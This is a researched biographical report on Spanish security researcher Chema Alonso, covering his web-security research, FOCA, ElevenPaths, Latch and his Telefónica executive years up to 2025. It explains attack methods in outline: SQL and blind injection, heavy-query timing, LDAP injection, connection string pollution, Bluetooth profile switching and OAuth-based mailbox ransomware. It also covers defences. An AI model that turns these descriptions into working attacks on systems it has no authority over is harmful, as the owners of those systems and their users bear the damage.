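# Chema Alonso: his career in computer security, at Telefónica and after

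## Who is Chema Alonso, and how did he make his name in security?

Chema Alonso (José María Alonso Cebrián) is a Spanish computer security specialist who rose from research and consultancy to senior posts in large technology companies. He was born in 1975 in Móstoles, a town on the edge of Madrid. In 1999 he founded Informática 64, a security consultancy in Madrid, which he ran until 2013. In June of that year the telephone company Telefónica launched a security company, ElevenPaths, with Alonso as its head. He joined Telefónica's executive committee in 2016 as Chief Data Officer, later became Chief Digital Consumer Officer, and was finally Chief Digital Officer until March 2025. In August 2025 he joined Cloudflare, an American company whose network delivers and protects other organisations' websites, as vice president and head of international development. According to Economía Digital's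 *Chema Alonso, el 'antiguo hacker' de Telefónica, se incorpora a Meta* (2026), he was to start at Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, on 23 November 2026 as vice president of product management. Mohorte (2026), writing about the move that day in *De Telefónica a Meta*, remembered him as Telefónica's star hacker.

Accounts differ on when Alonso joined Telefónica. Lacort (2025), in *Chema Alonso abandona Telefónica*, gives 2012, while *Chema Alonso*, a speaker biography from the Barcelona start-up fair 4YFN, gives 2013, which fits the launch of ElevenPaths. He already had a reputation when he arrived, built over about a decade of research, teaching and conference talks, nearly all on how web applications and published files reveal more than their owners intend. Lacort describes how odd he looked at the top of a conservative multinational, as a technical man with no business-school background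 who wore a blue woollen hat.

### Education

Alonso studied technical engineering in computing at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, then took the higher engineering degree and a doctorate at the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos (URJC), according to URJC's press notice *El director digital de Telefónica, Chema Alonso, doctor honoris causa* (2020). In the Spanish system of the time, technical engineering was a separate, shorter degree, usually lasting three years. Graduates could go on to the full engineering degree, at a different university if they liked.

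INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, makes the same division in its biography of him and names the first degree more exactly, as Technical Engineer in Computer Systems. Other biographies merge the two degrees. 4YFN's, for example, says he studied computer engineering at the Politécnica and took a doctorate in cybersecurity at URJC, which leaves out the second engineering degree. The mistake is easy to make in English, where "computer engineering" could mean either degree.

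Alonso earned his doctorate well into his working life. *Seguridad en bases de datos*, an open textbook on database security by Alonso Cebrián, Díaz Sáez and colleagues, introduces him as a URJC computer engineer who was still finishing a thesis on the security of web applications. He already worked in that field, and Microsoft had been giving him its Most Valuable Professional award, for outside experts on its products, since 2004. INCIBE describes the finished doctorate as one in computer security, but neither INCIBE nor 4YFN gives the thesis's title or year. URJC gave him an honorary doctorate in January 2020, and Garcia Hemonnet, who reported on the ceremony for the university, confirms that he had also earned an ordinary one there.

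### Informática 64 and the blog

4YFN dates the founding of Informática 64 to 1999. Nerdearla's *Chema Alonso*, a biography from a Latin American technology festival, says that he founded the company, worked in it and directed it for 14 years, which would be until 2013. Both biographies credit Alonso alone with the founding. 4YFN also says he spent 14 years at Telefónica, but this contradicts its own starting date of 2013. It may have confused his time at the two companies.

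Training was a large part of the work, and it is best documented on Alonso's blog, *Un informático en el lado del mal* (roughly "A computer guy on the side of evil"). The post *Ekoparty 6th* (2010) gives the line-up for a hacker conference in Buenos Aires where he was about to teach. In the preceding days he had advertised the autumn's courses: hands-on laboratory sessions in Madrid, online classes in computer forensics with his colleague Juan Garrido, and the sixth run of a security course held on Friday afternoons. He and Garrido were also due to teach at a conference in Barcelona, Garrido on forensics and Alonso on web injection. The Asegúr@IT Camp, a weekend of talks in El Escorial, was planned for late October, and Informática 64 had ordered a table-football table for a championship there.

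Alonso spoke regularly on Microsoft's security tour of Spain, according to the textbook, and much of his research dealt with Microsoft's database and web server software.

In late August 2010 the blog carried at least one new post every day, on a wide range of subjects. One post covered an IBM report of 4,396 new software vulnerabilities in six months, more than half of them still without a fix. In another, Alonso discussed an Argentine court's ruling that Google and Yahoo did not have to answer for pages they merely indexed, and admitted he hadn't fully made up his mind. A guest wrote a tutorial on a data-gathering program. A running joke involved a pin-up calendar of security researchers, with months assigned to volunteers from Barcelona, Navarre and Argentina. Alonso signed off each of his own posts with "Saludos Malignos!" ("Evil greetings!"). Readers of the research news and jokes also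 saw the course dates, which probably helped the company's sales.

### SQL injection and questions with yes-or-no answers

In the Cloudflare video interview *From SQL Injection to Cloudflare VP* (Tomé and Alonso), Alonso traces his start as a hacker to a 1998 paper on SQL injection, from the year before he founded the company. No author is named in the programme's summary, but the paper was very probably the article that Jeff Forristal published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998 under the name rain.forest.puppy. Security researchers usually count that article as the first public description of the attack.

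SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, the database behind a web page runs text typed into the page as a command. *Seguridad en Aplicaciones Web*, a set of lecture slides from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, gives the standard example. A login page builds a query for the user with a certain name and password, and puts quotation marks around the typed name. If a visitor types a quotation mark of his own, the name ends early and the database reads the rest of his text as part of the query. In the slides, that text turns the password check into a comment, which the database skips, so it never checks the password.

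That example works because the page shows data or an error message. Often a site shows neither, but returns one page when the query finds something and a different page when it finds nothing. "Blind" injection uses that difference. The attacker asks the database a yes-or-no question, sees which page comes back, and asks the next. This is slower than reading the data directly, but it can still be quick. Suppose a hidden password has eight characters, each with 64 possibilities. Each question can halve the remaining possibilities, so six questions identify one character and 48 identify the whole password, which a program can do in seconds.

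Others had worked out blind SQL injection before Alonso, who widened the conditions under which it works. When a site returns the same page whatever the database finds, an attacker can still get answers by telling the database to pause whenever the answer is yes. But some databases have no pause command, and administrators can block it on those that do. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in 2008, Alonso and José Parada of Microsoft showed a way round this with "heavy queries". These make the database do something slow, such as combining several large tables, only when the answer is yes, so a slow reply means yes. Blocking the pause command doesn't prevent this, because the delay comes from ordinary database operations.

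He and Parada applied the same reasoning to LDAP, the protocol that many organisations use to look up staff accounts and permissions in a central directory. An LDAP search is a filter made of conditions in brackets, so typed text that contains brackets can add or cancel conditions. Slides on the wiki of OWASP, a web application security foundation, describe the blind version as having binary logic, in which the directory either returns an entry or doesn't and the attacker builds up the answer from those results.

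### Connection String Parameter Pollution

The work that took Alonso to most conferences in 2010 concerned an earlier moment, when the web application logs in to its database. To do so it sends a connection string, a line of settings separated by semicolons. Alonso (2010), in *Connection String Parameter Pollution*, the slides for the Black Hat security conference in Washington, shows the usual contents: the address of the server, the name of the database, a user name and a password. With invented values it looks like this:

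`Data Source=server1; Initial Catalog=shop; User Id=ana; Password=1234;`

Most applications keep this line fixed and hidden. But some tools build it from what the visitor types, especially the web panels that hosting companies' customers use to manage their databases. If the tool inserts the typed text without checking it, a semicolon in the password box ends the password, and whatever follows counts as another setting. That setting may repeat one earlier in the line. If the database software uses the last value, the visitor's setting replaces the programmer's.

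In *Parameter Pollution in Connection Strings Attack*, the abstract of his talk at the German conference Troopers, Alonso says an attacker could use this method to change how the connection behaves, which server it goes to, and how the user proves who he is. By changing the server address, the attacker can make the web server connect to databases inside the company's network that outsiders can't reach, or to his own machine, which exposes the web server's credentials. By changing the authentication method, he may get the web server to log in under its own account, so that he needs no password. The abstract names Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle as databases where this works.

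Prince (2010), in *Researchers Present Web Application Attack Targeting Database Connection*, reported the first presentation, which Alonso gave at Black Hat with independent researcher Jose Palazon. Alonso also spoke on the subject at DEF CON on 31 July. *Connection String Parameter Attacks* (2010), the entry for that talk in the hacker conference archive InfoconDB, describes the danger as greatest at hosting companies. That makes sense because one panel at a hosting company serves many customers, so a weakness in it exposes all of them.

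Alonso, Fernandez, Alejandro Martín and Antonio Guzmán published the academic version, *Connection String Parameter Pollution Attacks*, in 2010. Martín and Guzmán are also co-authors of the database textbook. The abstract describes a "total absence of background" on the threat, which is a little strong, since the paper's own reference list includes work by Luca Carettoni and Stefano di Paola on HTTP Parameter Pollution. In that attack, an attacker slips extra separators into a web request so that a second value overrides the first. The principle is the same, and the name is nearly the same. The Spanish group added to this work by discovering that database logins had the weakness too, demonstrating how much an attacker gains there, and searching for real products with the fault.

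The search found several, and their makers' responses were uneven. Alonso reports in the Troopers slides that the vendor myLittleTools had published a security advisory and a patch. Nobody maintained ASP.NET Enterprise Manager any more, though many control panels still relied on it, so he advised its users to fix the code themselves. The copy of Microsoft's Web Data Administrator on the code-sharing site CodePlex was safe, but Microsoft's own website still offered an old, unsafe one.

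The fix was simpler, because Microsoft already supplied programmers with a component, ConnectionStringBuilder, that assembles the line and treats a typed semicolon as an ordinary character. Alonso recommended using it, or at least filtering out semicolons. He also advised companies to restrict their web servers' outgoing connections, so that a server can't contact an attacker's machine, and to review the permissions of the server's own account.

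### FOCA

The program FOCA probably did more than anything else Informática 64 made to get Alonso known outside specialist circles. The name stands for Fingerprinting Organizations with Collected Archives, and *foca* is Spanish for seal, the animal. The American trade site Dark Reading ran an article on the program on 30 June 2009.

FOCA analyses metadata, the information a file contains about itself, such as its author, the software used to create it and its folder path. Word processors and spreadsheets add it automatically, and few people look at it before putting a document on a website. FOCA finds and downloads the documents an organisation has published, extracts their metadata and combines the results.

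An invented case shows why the last step matters. Say a town council has three files on its website.

| File | What the metadata contains |
|---|---|
| Annual report | Author "mgarcia"; written in a 2003 version of Word |
| Budget spreadsheet | Last saved by "jlopez" in a folder on a server called FINANCE02 |
| Presentation | A link to 10.1.4.20, an address that works only inside the council's network |

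Two user names are enough to suggest that logins consist of an initial plus a surname, and an outsider can then use the website's staff page to guess other logins. The outsider also learns that someone's computer may still be running old software with well-known flaws, what the finance department's file server is called, and that addresses on the internal network start with 10.1.4. All of this information was in documents the council published on purpose, so the outsider didn't have to break into anything.

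Whenever FOCA found an internal address, it queried the organisation's name servers, which match names with addresses, about the rest of that address range, as Alonso explained on El lado del mal in August 2010. A badly configured name server would answer, allowing FOCA to map a whole section of the network instead of one machine. If no document contained an internal address, this search could not begin, so Alonso gave FOCA a homemade spreadsheet with a link to an address in the range of interest, which the program treated like any other discovery.

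Before FOCA, Christian Martorella's program Metagoofil already collected documents for their metadata. FOCA went further by combining the scattered details into a picture of the network behind them. It was also a company product under steady development. Version 2.5.1, released on 24 August 2010, fixed a stability fault, made downloads faster and found more in its name-server search. Alonso credited the release to his colleagues.

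## How did Informática 64 become ElevenPaths, and what did ElevenPaths make?

Telefónica Digital, Telefónica's division for new digital businesses, launched ElevenPaths (at first written "Eleven Paths") in June 2013. ElevenPaths' first engineers came from Informática 64. It is less clear whether Telefónica also bought Informática 64.

### The 2013 launch

The trade news site Mobile World Live reported the launch of a company that would run as an "autonomous business unit", with the flexibility of a start-up, and would bring Informática 64's engineers and experts into Telefónica. It called Alonso the chief executive of Informática 64, while the Spanish trade outlet Newsbook called him its former chief executive and added that he would report directly to Matthew Key, the head of Telefónica Digital. Neither report mentioned Telefónica buying Informática 64. Softpedia's *Telecoms Giant Telefónica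 Launches New IT Security Firm Eleven Paths* described Informática 64, rather confusingly, as "the company where Eleven Paths was founded", and said that several of its engineers were joining Alonso.

In a later, simpler account, 4YFN says Telefónica acquired Informática 64 and renamed it ElevenPaths. But NetLaw's *Telefónica Digital España, S.L.U*, a partner profile on a Bulgarian website, matches the 2013 reports in describing ElevenPaths as a company that Telefónica created that year.

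Legally, buying a company means taking on its contracts and debts along with its staff, while hiring the staff and buying the software leaves the old company with its founder. The launch reports fit both, because the same engineers would have worked under a new name either way.

ElevenPaths was a brand, and the company behind it had a different name. In *Gestión de identidades digitales basada en el paradigma de la reducción*, which describes the firm's main product, Alonso, Guzmán and Muñoz (2014) gave their employer as Telefónica Digital Identity & Privacy and used ElevenPaths email addresses. A limited company with that employer's name existed until May 2016, when Telefónica Digital España absorbed it, according to BORME's *Telefónica Digital España, S.L.U.* (2016), a merger notice in the official gazette of Spain's company register. 4YFN is wrong about the renaming if Telefónica set that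 company up from nothing in 2013, but nearly right if Telefónica bought Informática 64 and changed its registered name. Informática 64's own entries in the register should show which happened.

Telefónica very likely made a deal for at least some of Informática 64's software, as well as taking on its staff, because ElevenPaths soon controlled FOCA, the consultancy's metadata program. A post on Think Big, Telefónica's business blog, announced a "final version" of FOCA and said the company had discontinued the program to turn it into a professional service. The form of the deal is unconfirmed, and neither the two 2013 trade reports nor 4YFN gives a price.

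In the Cloudflare interview with Tomé and Alonso, Alonso recalls telling Telefónica "you don't have enough money to make me work for you". He went on to work there for more than a decade, but the programme's summary doesn't include what changed his mind. His remark is about Telefónica hiring him, so it doesn't show whether Telefónica bought his company.

### Latch

ElevenPaths presented itself to the public at an "Innovation Day" in Madrid on 12 December 2013. Its main new product was Latch, a phone app that let people switch off their online accounts when they weren't using them.

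Latch is based on the observation that a login page accepts the right password at any hour, from anyone, even if the account's owner uses it for only ten minutes a day. Alonso and his co-authors compare Latch to a bolt on the inside of a front door. While the bolt is across, a burglar with a copy of the key still can't get in.

It works in two stages. First the user pairs an account with Latch, which links the account at the service to the user's Latch account. After that, each login goes as follows:

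1. The user sets the account to "on" or "off" in the phone app, and Latch's server stores the setting.
2. Someone enters a user name and password at the service.
3. The service asks Latch's server for the current setting.
4. If the answer is "off", the service refuses the login, even if the password is correct, and the user gets an alert.

Suppose Ana runs a small shop's website and has used the same password for her hosting account and a gardening forum. Thieves copy the forum's password list and try her details on the hosting company's control panel overnight. The password is right, but they can't log in because Ana switched the account off before going to bed. She also learns from an alert on her phone that somebody has her password, which she might otherwise not have discovered for months, and she changes it in the morning.

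If the thieves had tried while Ana was working on the site, they would have got in. Latch reduces this risk with a timer that locks an account again automatically, and with a setting that locks it after a single login. A service can also put a separate lock on each operation, so a bank customer could leave the login unlocked but keep transfers locked.

Latch also relies on the service to check whether a lock is open, so it can only protect services that have agreed to do so. Alonso and his colleagues deliberately let the service ignore Latch's response, so that a slow or missing response wouldn't force a company to shut out its customers. A lock on the login page doesn't stop malicious software from taking over a session after the user has logged in. It also doesn't stop an attacker from using SQL injection, the subject of much of Alonso's earlier research, to read the database without logging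 in. Anyone who gains control of the user's Latch account can open the locks.

The 2014 paper also tries to put the benefit into figures. It defines the relative risk, RR, as the probability that an attack succeeds on an exposed account divided by the probability that it succeeds on an unexposed one. The share of successful attacks that locking would have prevented is then:

`(RR − 1) / RR`

If, for example, four attacks in a thousand succeeded against open accounts and one in a thousand against locked ones, RR would be 4, and locking would have prevented three quarters of the successful attacks on the open accounts. The formula is standard in epidemiology. The paper's weakness is that it doesn't measure RR, and relies only on its authors' professional experience that RR is greater than 1. That is easy to believe, but whether Latch is worth the trouble depends on how much greater RR is, which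 the formula can't determine.

### How many people used it

At launch, Latch worked only with some of Telefónica's own services and the control panel of Acens, a hosting company, according to The Fonecast's *Telefonica introduces 'Latch' security service to help consumers protect their online identity* (2013). Telefónica said it was talking to international providers.

The best adoption figures for Latch are the company's own, from the 2014 paper. Latch had about 50,000 registered users in the first quarter of 2014. After four months, more than 600 service providers had integrated it, including the bank Cajamar, the clothing group Cortefiel and the universities of Salamanca and La Rioja. ElevenPaths had made integration fairly easy by supplying plugins for common website software such as WordPress, Drupal and Joomla.

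Joomla, a program for building and running websites, had the most Latch users of any service, with 24,797 paired accounts. Of these users, 69% had set some form of automatic locking, and 17% also had Latch send a one-time code to their phones at login. Latch blocked 22% of access requests even though the credentials were valid. Alonso and his co-authors count all of these requests as illegitimate attempts, which is probably an overcount, because an owner who forgets to unlock the account before logging in produces the same record as a thief.

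A much larger number in the paper comes from a forecast of how much card fraud Latch might prevent in online shopping. The forecast simulates the app's spread through Western Europe, using a growth trend based on International Telecommunication Union data. It reaches 166 million users by the end of 2015, with savings at that point of about €89 million. That many users would have been two in five Western Europeans, although hardly any big international websites supported the app.

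Latch's limited support for other services remained a problem. A later post on Think Big acknowledged that many users had asked where they could use Latch, expressed regret for the gaps, and announced that it now worked with Dropbox and Facebook. The company also ran contests for outside programmers who wrote new plugins, and in December 2016 it was advertising a $5,000 prize.

### DirtyTooth and RansomCloud

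Alonso kept publishing attacks while he ran a business that sold defences. Two attacks from these years exploited permissions that people grant without realising how much they cover.

DirtyTooth concerns Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between a phone and devices such as speakers. Every Bluetooth device uses one or more "profiles", each allowing certain functions. One profile lets a speaker receive music, and another lets a car's hands-free kit read the phone's address book. A device can change profile after pairing. In *DirtyTooth*, Alonso, González and colleagues tested how phones responded to this change and found that the iPhone's operating system, iOS, allowed it without notifying the user.

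A malicious device could therefore pair as a speaker and, moments later, request the address book. The iPhone shared contacts by default, so the device received them, along with the call history and the owner's contact card. The music kept playing, so the owner had no reason to suspect anything. Text messages were safer because the iPhone did not share them by default.

The paper lists iOS 10.3.3, earlier versions, and a test version of iOS 11 as affected. Alonso presented the work at the ToorCon conference in San Diego on 2 September 2017, according to InfoconDB's *DirtyTooth* (2017).

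Alonso says in Cloudflare's *This Week in NET* (2026) that Apple called the behaviour "a feature" until its co-founder Steve Wozniak got involved. The programme's summary doesn't explain what Wozniak did, and Apple's side of the story is missing. Apple's first answer had some basis. The researchers themselves called DirtyTooth a "trick or hack" that took advantage of a potentially dangerous configuration, and each part of it worked as designed. Cars need the address book, and drivers don't want to approve the request every morning. The problem was that the owner had only agreed to connect to a loudspeaker. Apple seems to have changed its mind, since the weakness affects only versions of iOS before 11.2.

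RansomCloud moved the same problem to email. Ordinary ransomware encrypts the files on a computer, and its operators demand money for the key. Alonso's demonstration targeted mailboxes held by online providers instead. NetSec.news' *RansomCloud Attack Encrypts Cloud-Based Emails* describes it as a white-hat hacker's proof of concept and says it works against any email provider that lets outside apps in through OAuth, a standard that apps use to ask for access to an account. The victim receives a message that appears to come from a well-known company and approves what looks like a useful app, which gives the app permission to read and change the mailbox. The app then encrypts the messages.

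The attacker never needs the password, so a stronger one wouldn't help. Latch wouldn't necessarily help either, since the owner has logged in properly and approved the access. *Mejlsäkerhet igen*, a Swedish post by the security company Trend Micro about a demonstration by the American hacker Kevin Mitnick, recommends that organisations stop their staff from granting access to outside apps, which the default settings allowed. This works but is somewhat inconvenient, because it also blocks legitimate apps.

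### Purchases, and the end of a separate company

ElevenPaths also grew by buying technology. Telefónica announced one such deal in *ElevenPaths acquires GesConsultor (Gesdatos), the leading Governance, Risk & Compliance platform* (2015). The software helps organisations track their risks and the laws and standards they must meet, and more than 10,000 organisations were using it. ElevenPaths, which had previously relied on other firms' products for this work, took on the software and its development team and renamed the product SandaS GRC. Govertis, the firm that had created it, stayed independent and became a distributor.

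By 2016 Alonso had become chairman of ElevenPaths and Chief Data Officer of Telefónica, according to a Think Big post about the company's Security Innovation Day that year. At the event he announced the purchase of Shadow, a technology for securing and tracing documents, from the research centre Gradiant. Shadow suited ElevenPaths, whose founder had become known for his work on the information that documents unintentionally reveal.

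ElevenPaths bought Govertis itself in August 2020. Wayra, Telefónica's start-up investment arm, had invested in the firm in 2018. Telefónica (2020) dates the cooperation between Govertis and ElevenPaths to 2012, a year before ElevenPaths existed, so the first contacts were presumably with Informática 64 or some part of Telefónica. Neither the 2015 nor the 2020 announcement gives a price.

The 2020 announcement names Pedro Pablo Pérez as chief executive and describes ElevenPaths as the cybersecurity company of Telefónica Tech, the group's business for selling digital services to companies. It reports security revenue of €497 million for 2019, up 26.5% in a year, and more than 2,500 security staff. Those figures cover a far larger operation than the one Alonso started with, so they don't show how much Latch and its sister products sold.

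The legal reorganisation was already under way. BORME records that in February 2020 Telefónica created Telefónica Cybersecurity Tech from the security business of one of its older subsidiaries. In June Telefónica Digital España, which had absorbed ElevenPaths' original legal company four years before, transferred its own cybersecurity unit to the new company. BORME's notice of that transfer doesn't name ElevenPaths, but the unit's description and owner both fit. The notice shows Telefónica Digital España reducing its capital and reserves by about €24.5 million in total, an accounting figure for the unit in 2020 that doesn't indicate what Telefónica paid in 2013.

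*Telefónica Tech crosses paths with ElevenPaths*, a TelcoTitans trade report based on unnamed industry sources, said that Telefónica Tech was to absorb ElevenPaths and that Pérez would stay. The company came to describe itself as the cybersecurity "team" of Telefónica Tech in *ElevenPaths*, its author page on Telefónica's Think Big blog. By July 2021, BORME listed the legal company as Telefónica Cybersecurity & Cloud Tech. In the summer of 2026 it was still active and preparing to absorb Altostratus Solutions, another Telefónica subsidiary (BORME, 2026).

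## What did he do as Telefónica's data and digital chief, and why did he leave?

Alonso sat on Telefónica's executive committee from May 2016 to March 2025. He was first responsible for data and security, and by the end he ran most of the company's new digital technology. He left seven weeks after the board removed the chairman who had promoted him, so it is not obvious whether he lost his job because of that change or because his projects had disappointed.

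### Three posts

| Post | Period | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Data Officer | May 2016 to about January 2020 | Fourth Platform, big data, advertising, security |
| Chief Digital Consumer Officer | About January 2020 to at least July 2021 | Online sales and customer service, products for the home, Aura, innovation |
| Chief Digital Officer | By early 2023 to March 2025 | Innovation, data, platforms, digital products and services |

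José María Álvarez-Pallete, who became Telefónica's chairman in April 2016, made Alonso Chief Data Officer that year. El Mundo covered the appointment on 26 May, in a report that Lacort cites. The fullest description of the job is in a biography attached to ESADE Alumni's *A cold war has been taking place on the internet*, a business school's account of a talk he gave. Alonso ran the Fourth Platform, the advertising and big data strategy, and a team working on a "personal data bank", and was in charge of "global cyber security and data security".

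Telefónica (2020) described his next job, Chief Digital Consumer Officer, on 30 January 2020. He was to make sales and customer service faster and more digital, develop products for the home, and oversee innovation, including Wayra's start-up investments. Francisco José Montalvo, who already managed the Fourth Platform project, became Chief Data Officer in Alonso's new unit.

Some of the other managers' names also appear in Alonso's research. Antonio Guzmán, who co-wrote the papers on connection strings and Latch, took charge of products for the home. José Palazón became the unit's chief technology officer and José Parada its chief information security officer. They are very probably the men who presented attacks with Alonso at Black Hat in 2010 and DEF CON in 2008.

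The date of his last promotion is less certain. INCIBE's conference listing *Weaponizing Features* still gives his title as Chief Digital Consumer Officer on Tuesday 13 July, probably in 2021, when that date fell on a Tuesday. He seems to have been Chief Digital Officer by early 2023, at the time of the Mobile World Congress, the industry's annual fair in Barcelona. According to Telefónica's profile of him, the post covered innovation, data, platforms, and digital products and services. The company later merged its digital and research units into Telefónica Innovación Digital and put Alonso in charge, according to the summaries in TelcoTitans' *All Chema Alonso articles*. In that role he reported to Mark Evans, the chief strategy and development officer.

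### The Fourth Platform and Aura

A telephone company keeps information about each customer in many places. The network records where a phone connects and how much data it uses, the billing system holds the contract, and the television service logs what the household watches. Telefónica referred to its networks, its IT systems, and its products and services as its first three platforms. The Fourth Platform collected the data from all of them and converted it to a common format, so that one program could use everything the company knew about a customer.

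Aura was the part customers would see. Alonso presented it in Barcelona on 26 February 2017, wearing Microsoft's augmented reality glasses to follow the data through the company's systems. Telefónica (2017) said customers could ask Aura about their services, report a fault and track its progress, control which devices used their home Wi-Fi, or get a warning when their data use was unusually high. It worked through a phone app and Amazon's Echo speaker.

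If a customer asks Aura whether she can watch Saturday's match, Microsoft's language software interprets the question. Telefónica's software then looks up which channel has the match and whether her television package includes that channel, and Aura tells her the answer. This requires data from both the billing system and the television schedule, so the common data store had to come first.

*Telefónica launches its ‘fourth platform’ in a bold move*, a 2017 assessment by the consultancy Analysys Mason, explains the commercial appeal. According to Telefónica, more than 45% of calls to customer support were questions about service plans, bills and television programmes, so a program that handled even half of them would save a great deal of staff time. But customers had to find it easier than talking to a person, and that was hard to guarantee. Telefónica gave all its demonstrations in English,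 while nearly 93% of its subscribers lived in countries where English isn't the main language.

Álvarez-Pallete's larger ambition was to keep Telefónica from being a "dumb pipe", as phone companies feared becoming, which carries other firms' profitable services and earns little itself. He told reporters that nobody could call Telefónica that any more. Sassard (2017) noted in *Telefonica bets on Aura to keep customers sweet* that the company didn't explain how Aura would make money and said the main aim was to keep existing customers. Martin Garner of the research firm CCS Insight told her that Telefónica would have to convince people Aura was more than a way to sell them things. Analysys Mason doubted that the advantage would last, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold similar technology to anyone who wanted it.

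Telefónica said at the launch that it had invested about €48 billion since 2012. That figure covers five years of spending on networks, IT systems and new products across the whole group, so it is not the cost of the Fourth Platform.

There is little evidence of results. In 2017 Telefónica planned to introduce Aura in six countries, including Spain, Brazil and Germany, within a year. In an announcement in January 2020, the company credited the Fourth Platform with "great internal efficiencies" in personalising offers and running call centres, but didn't quantify them or say how many people used Aura. It also said that a programme called Internet para Todos had brought mobile internet to more than a million people in remote parts of Peru. Alonso's new unit took on the programme only after that, so the figure is little evidence of his own work. Lacort counts the development of Aura in his favour,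 but adds that its implementation was another matter.

### The promise to give data back

The Fourth Platform gave Telefónica a much fuller picture of each customer, which raised privacy concerns. Alonso responded that customers should control their data. He made the case at a Wired conference in 2016, where he described how much location data reveals, such as where people live and whom they know. Wired's *Take back your data*, an admiring article that Telefónica republished on its blog, quotes him: "We believe the location data belongs to the person that generates the data". Álvarez-Pallete extended the principle to customers' data in general. In Telefónica's *To whom does data belong?*, he promises to make the data available to users and let them decide whether to share it.

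The design that Telefónica showed in 2017 gave each customer a "personal data space" holding the data they generated by using its services. A feature called Timeline would display this data by date. Customers could choose whether to let other organisations use conclusions drawn from it. For example, they could donate anonymous records of their movements to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to improve its response to disasters.

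This is a weaker kind of ownership than the slogan suggests. Customers would see their data and have a say in who else received it, but Telefónica would still hold it. To some extent it had to, because a mobile network needs a phone's rough location to deliver a call. The company also had commercial reasons to use the data, and Alonso ran its advertising strategy as well as the personal data bank. The two jobs are compatible if customers give real consent, so a good test of the promise would be how many people opened their data space and what they switched off. Telefónica's launch announcement came too early to include such figures, and its 2020 description of the Fourth Platform doesn't mention the data space.

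Lacort credits Alonso with helping to create a privacy centre at Telefónica that anticipated many of the concerns in the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. That is a little generous if the centre dates from his time as Chief Data Officer, because the EU adopted the law in April 2016, the month before his appointment. However, companies didn't have to comply until May 2018.

### WannaCry

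On Friday 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry infected computers on Telefónica's internal network in Spain. WannaCry was also a worm. Once on a machine, it searched the local network for other Windows computers with a particular flaw and copied itself to them without anyone opening a file. One infected computer could therefore endanger a whole office, and the quickest defence was to switch everything off.

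Telefónica told its staff over the loudspeakers and by email to turn off their computers. One email had the subject line "Urgent: turn off your computer now", according to IBTimes UK's *Telefónica hack*. The attackers wanted $300 in bitcoin to unlock the files. Unnamed sources told IBTimes UK that the attack had affected several hundred employees, a number it could not verify. Telefónica said the damage was limited to some internal computers and had not reached customers or services, according to Reuters' *Ransomware Attack Targeting Microsoft Windows Hits Spanish Telco Giant Telefonica* (2017).

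Alonso responded on Twitter during the attack, saying that the news "has been exaggerated" and that colleagues were working on the problem. This was defensible if he meant the effect on Telefónica's customers, whose phones and internet connections kept working. But it looked much worse as a comment on the attack in general, because WannaCry was forcing hospitals in England to turn patients away the same day.

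He also said on Twitter that he wasn't responsible. The trade site HardwareSfera reported this in *The WannaCry-based ransomware attack that nearly brought the world to a standstill* and accepted it, arguing that one careless employee can defeat any expert. That argument doesn't fit WannaCry very well. Alonso first wrote on his blog that the infection started with a mass email, but security companies that later studied the worm found that it mostly got in through computers exposed directly to the internet. Microsoft had also published a fix for the flaw on 14 March, two months before the attack. Big companies often test such fixes before installing them, in case they break other software, but the delay was embarrassing for a company that sold security services. Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode told Reuters that an attack on a large telephone company would worry everybody.

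It is harder to settle whether internal security was Alonso's job. A columnist in Hosteltur's *Un golpe de realidad* declined to judge how he had handled the incident, "if it was his responsibility". The ESADE biography puts him in charge of global cybersecurity and data security, but it also describes a new security unit built around products for companies and consumers, including ElevenPaths. He could have run a business that sold security without managing Telefónica's own computers, so he may well have been right that somebody else had direct charge of them. But with "global cyber security" in his job description, he could hardly expect outsiders to see the distinction.

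A week later he wrote to all of Telefónica's employees. Masterhacks' *Chema Alonso envía carta a empleados de Telefónica admitiendo errores*, which relies on El Mundo's copy of the letter, quotes him admitting that he had made a mistake by posting internal information or opinions on social media at the wrong moment. He warned that such errors could get out of control and harm the company. He defended the response, saying that Telefónica had cut off its internal network and alerted the data protection agency, the intelligence service and the police. He called the episode a warning to do better, and said he didn't want to boast. In the passages Masterhacks quotes, he apologises for what he said in public but doesn't explain why the computers lacked Microsoft's patch.

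His later account was more confident. In the ESADE talk, he said that Telefónica detected WannaCry at nine in the morning, had "neutralised" it by ten, and had everyone working normally by Monday, after 24 hours without email. According to his letter, the emergency operation continued until six on Tuesday evening. Both accounts can be true if stopping the worm took an hour and cleaning up took four days, but in the talk he made the recovery sound easier than it was.

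### Open Gateway and Kernel

By 2023 Telefónica also planned to earn more from its network through Open Gateway, a programme run by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. Open Gateway lets outside developers request information from a phone network through standard interfaces, known as APIs. Alonso became one of its main public advocates.

Banks, for example, can use Open Gateway to help prevent fraud. Many banks confirm a transfer by sending a code to the customer's phone. A thief can receive that code by persuading a phone shop to move the customer's number to a new SIM card, the chip that identifies a phone to the network. The bank can't see this change, but it can use Open Gateway to find out from the network operator whether the SIM card for that number has changed recently, say in the last day. If it has, the bank holds the transfer and checks with the customer some other way.

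The common standard matters because without it a bank would need a separate technical connection, and probably a separate contract, with each phone company its customers use. TelcoTitans reports that Telefónica's Brazilian company, Vivo, and its rivals Claro and TIM launched their first three standard interfaces together, mainly to help financial institutions prevent fraud.

Alonso told TelcoTitans before that launch that he expected the interfaces to start affecting revenue in the same financial year. TelcoTitans was less sure, and called his business model for them "suboptimal". At the Mobile World Congress in March 2025, Alonso announced wider sales agreements with Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Telefónica counted more than 50 partnerships. A partnership is an agreement to offer something, so we can't tell from this count how many banks were paying or how much. We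 couldn't tell from the group's total revenue either, which was €41.3 billion in 2024, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica rings top table changes*. If Open Gateway had brought in €50 million, that would have been little more than 0.1% of the total. Latch had faced a similar difficulty ten years earlier, since it too was only useful once other companies had connected to it.

Telefónica's core data and AI platform was called Kernel in these years, and Microsoft agreed to work on both Kernel and Open Gateway. Alonso also presented a range of AI, blockchain, cryptocurrency and quantum services under the brand TU, and Telefónica invested in the AI search company Perplexity. Most of this very wide portfolio depended on markets that hardly existed yet.

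### The change of leadership in 2025

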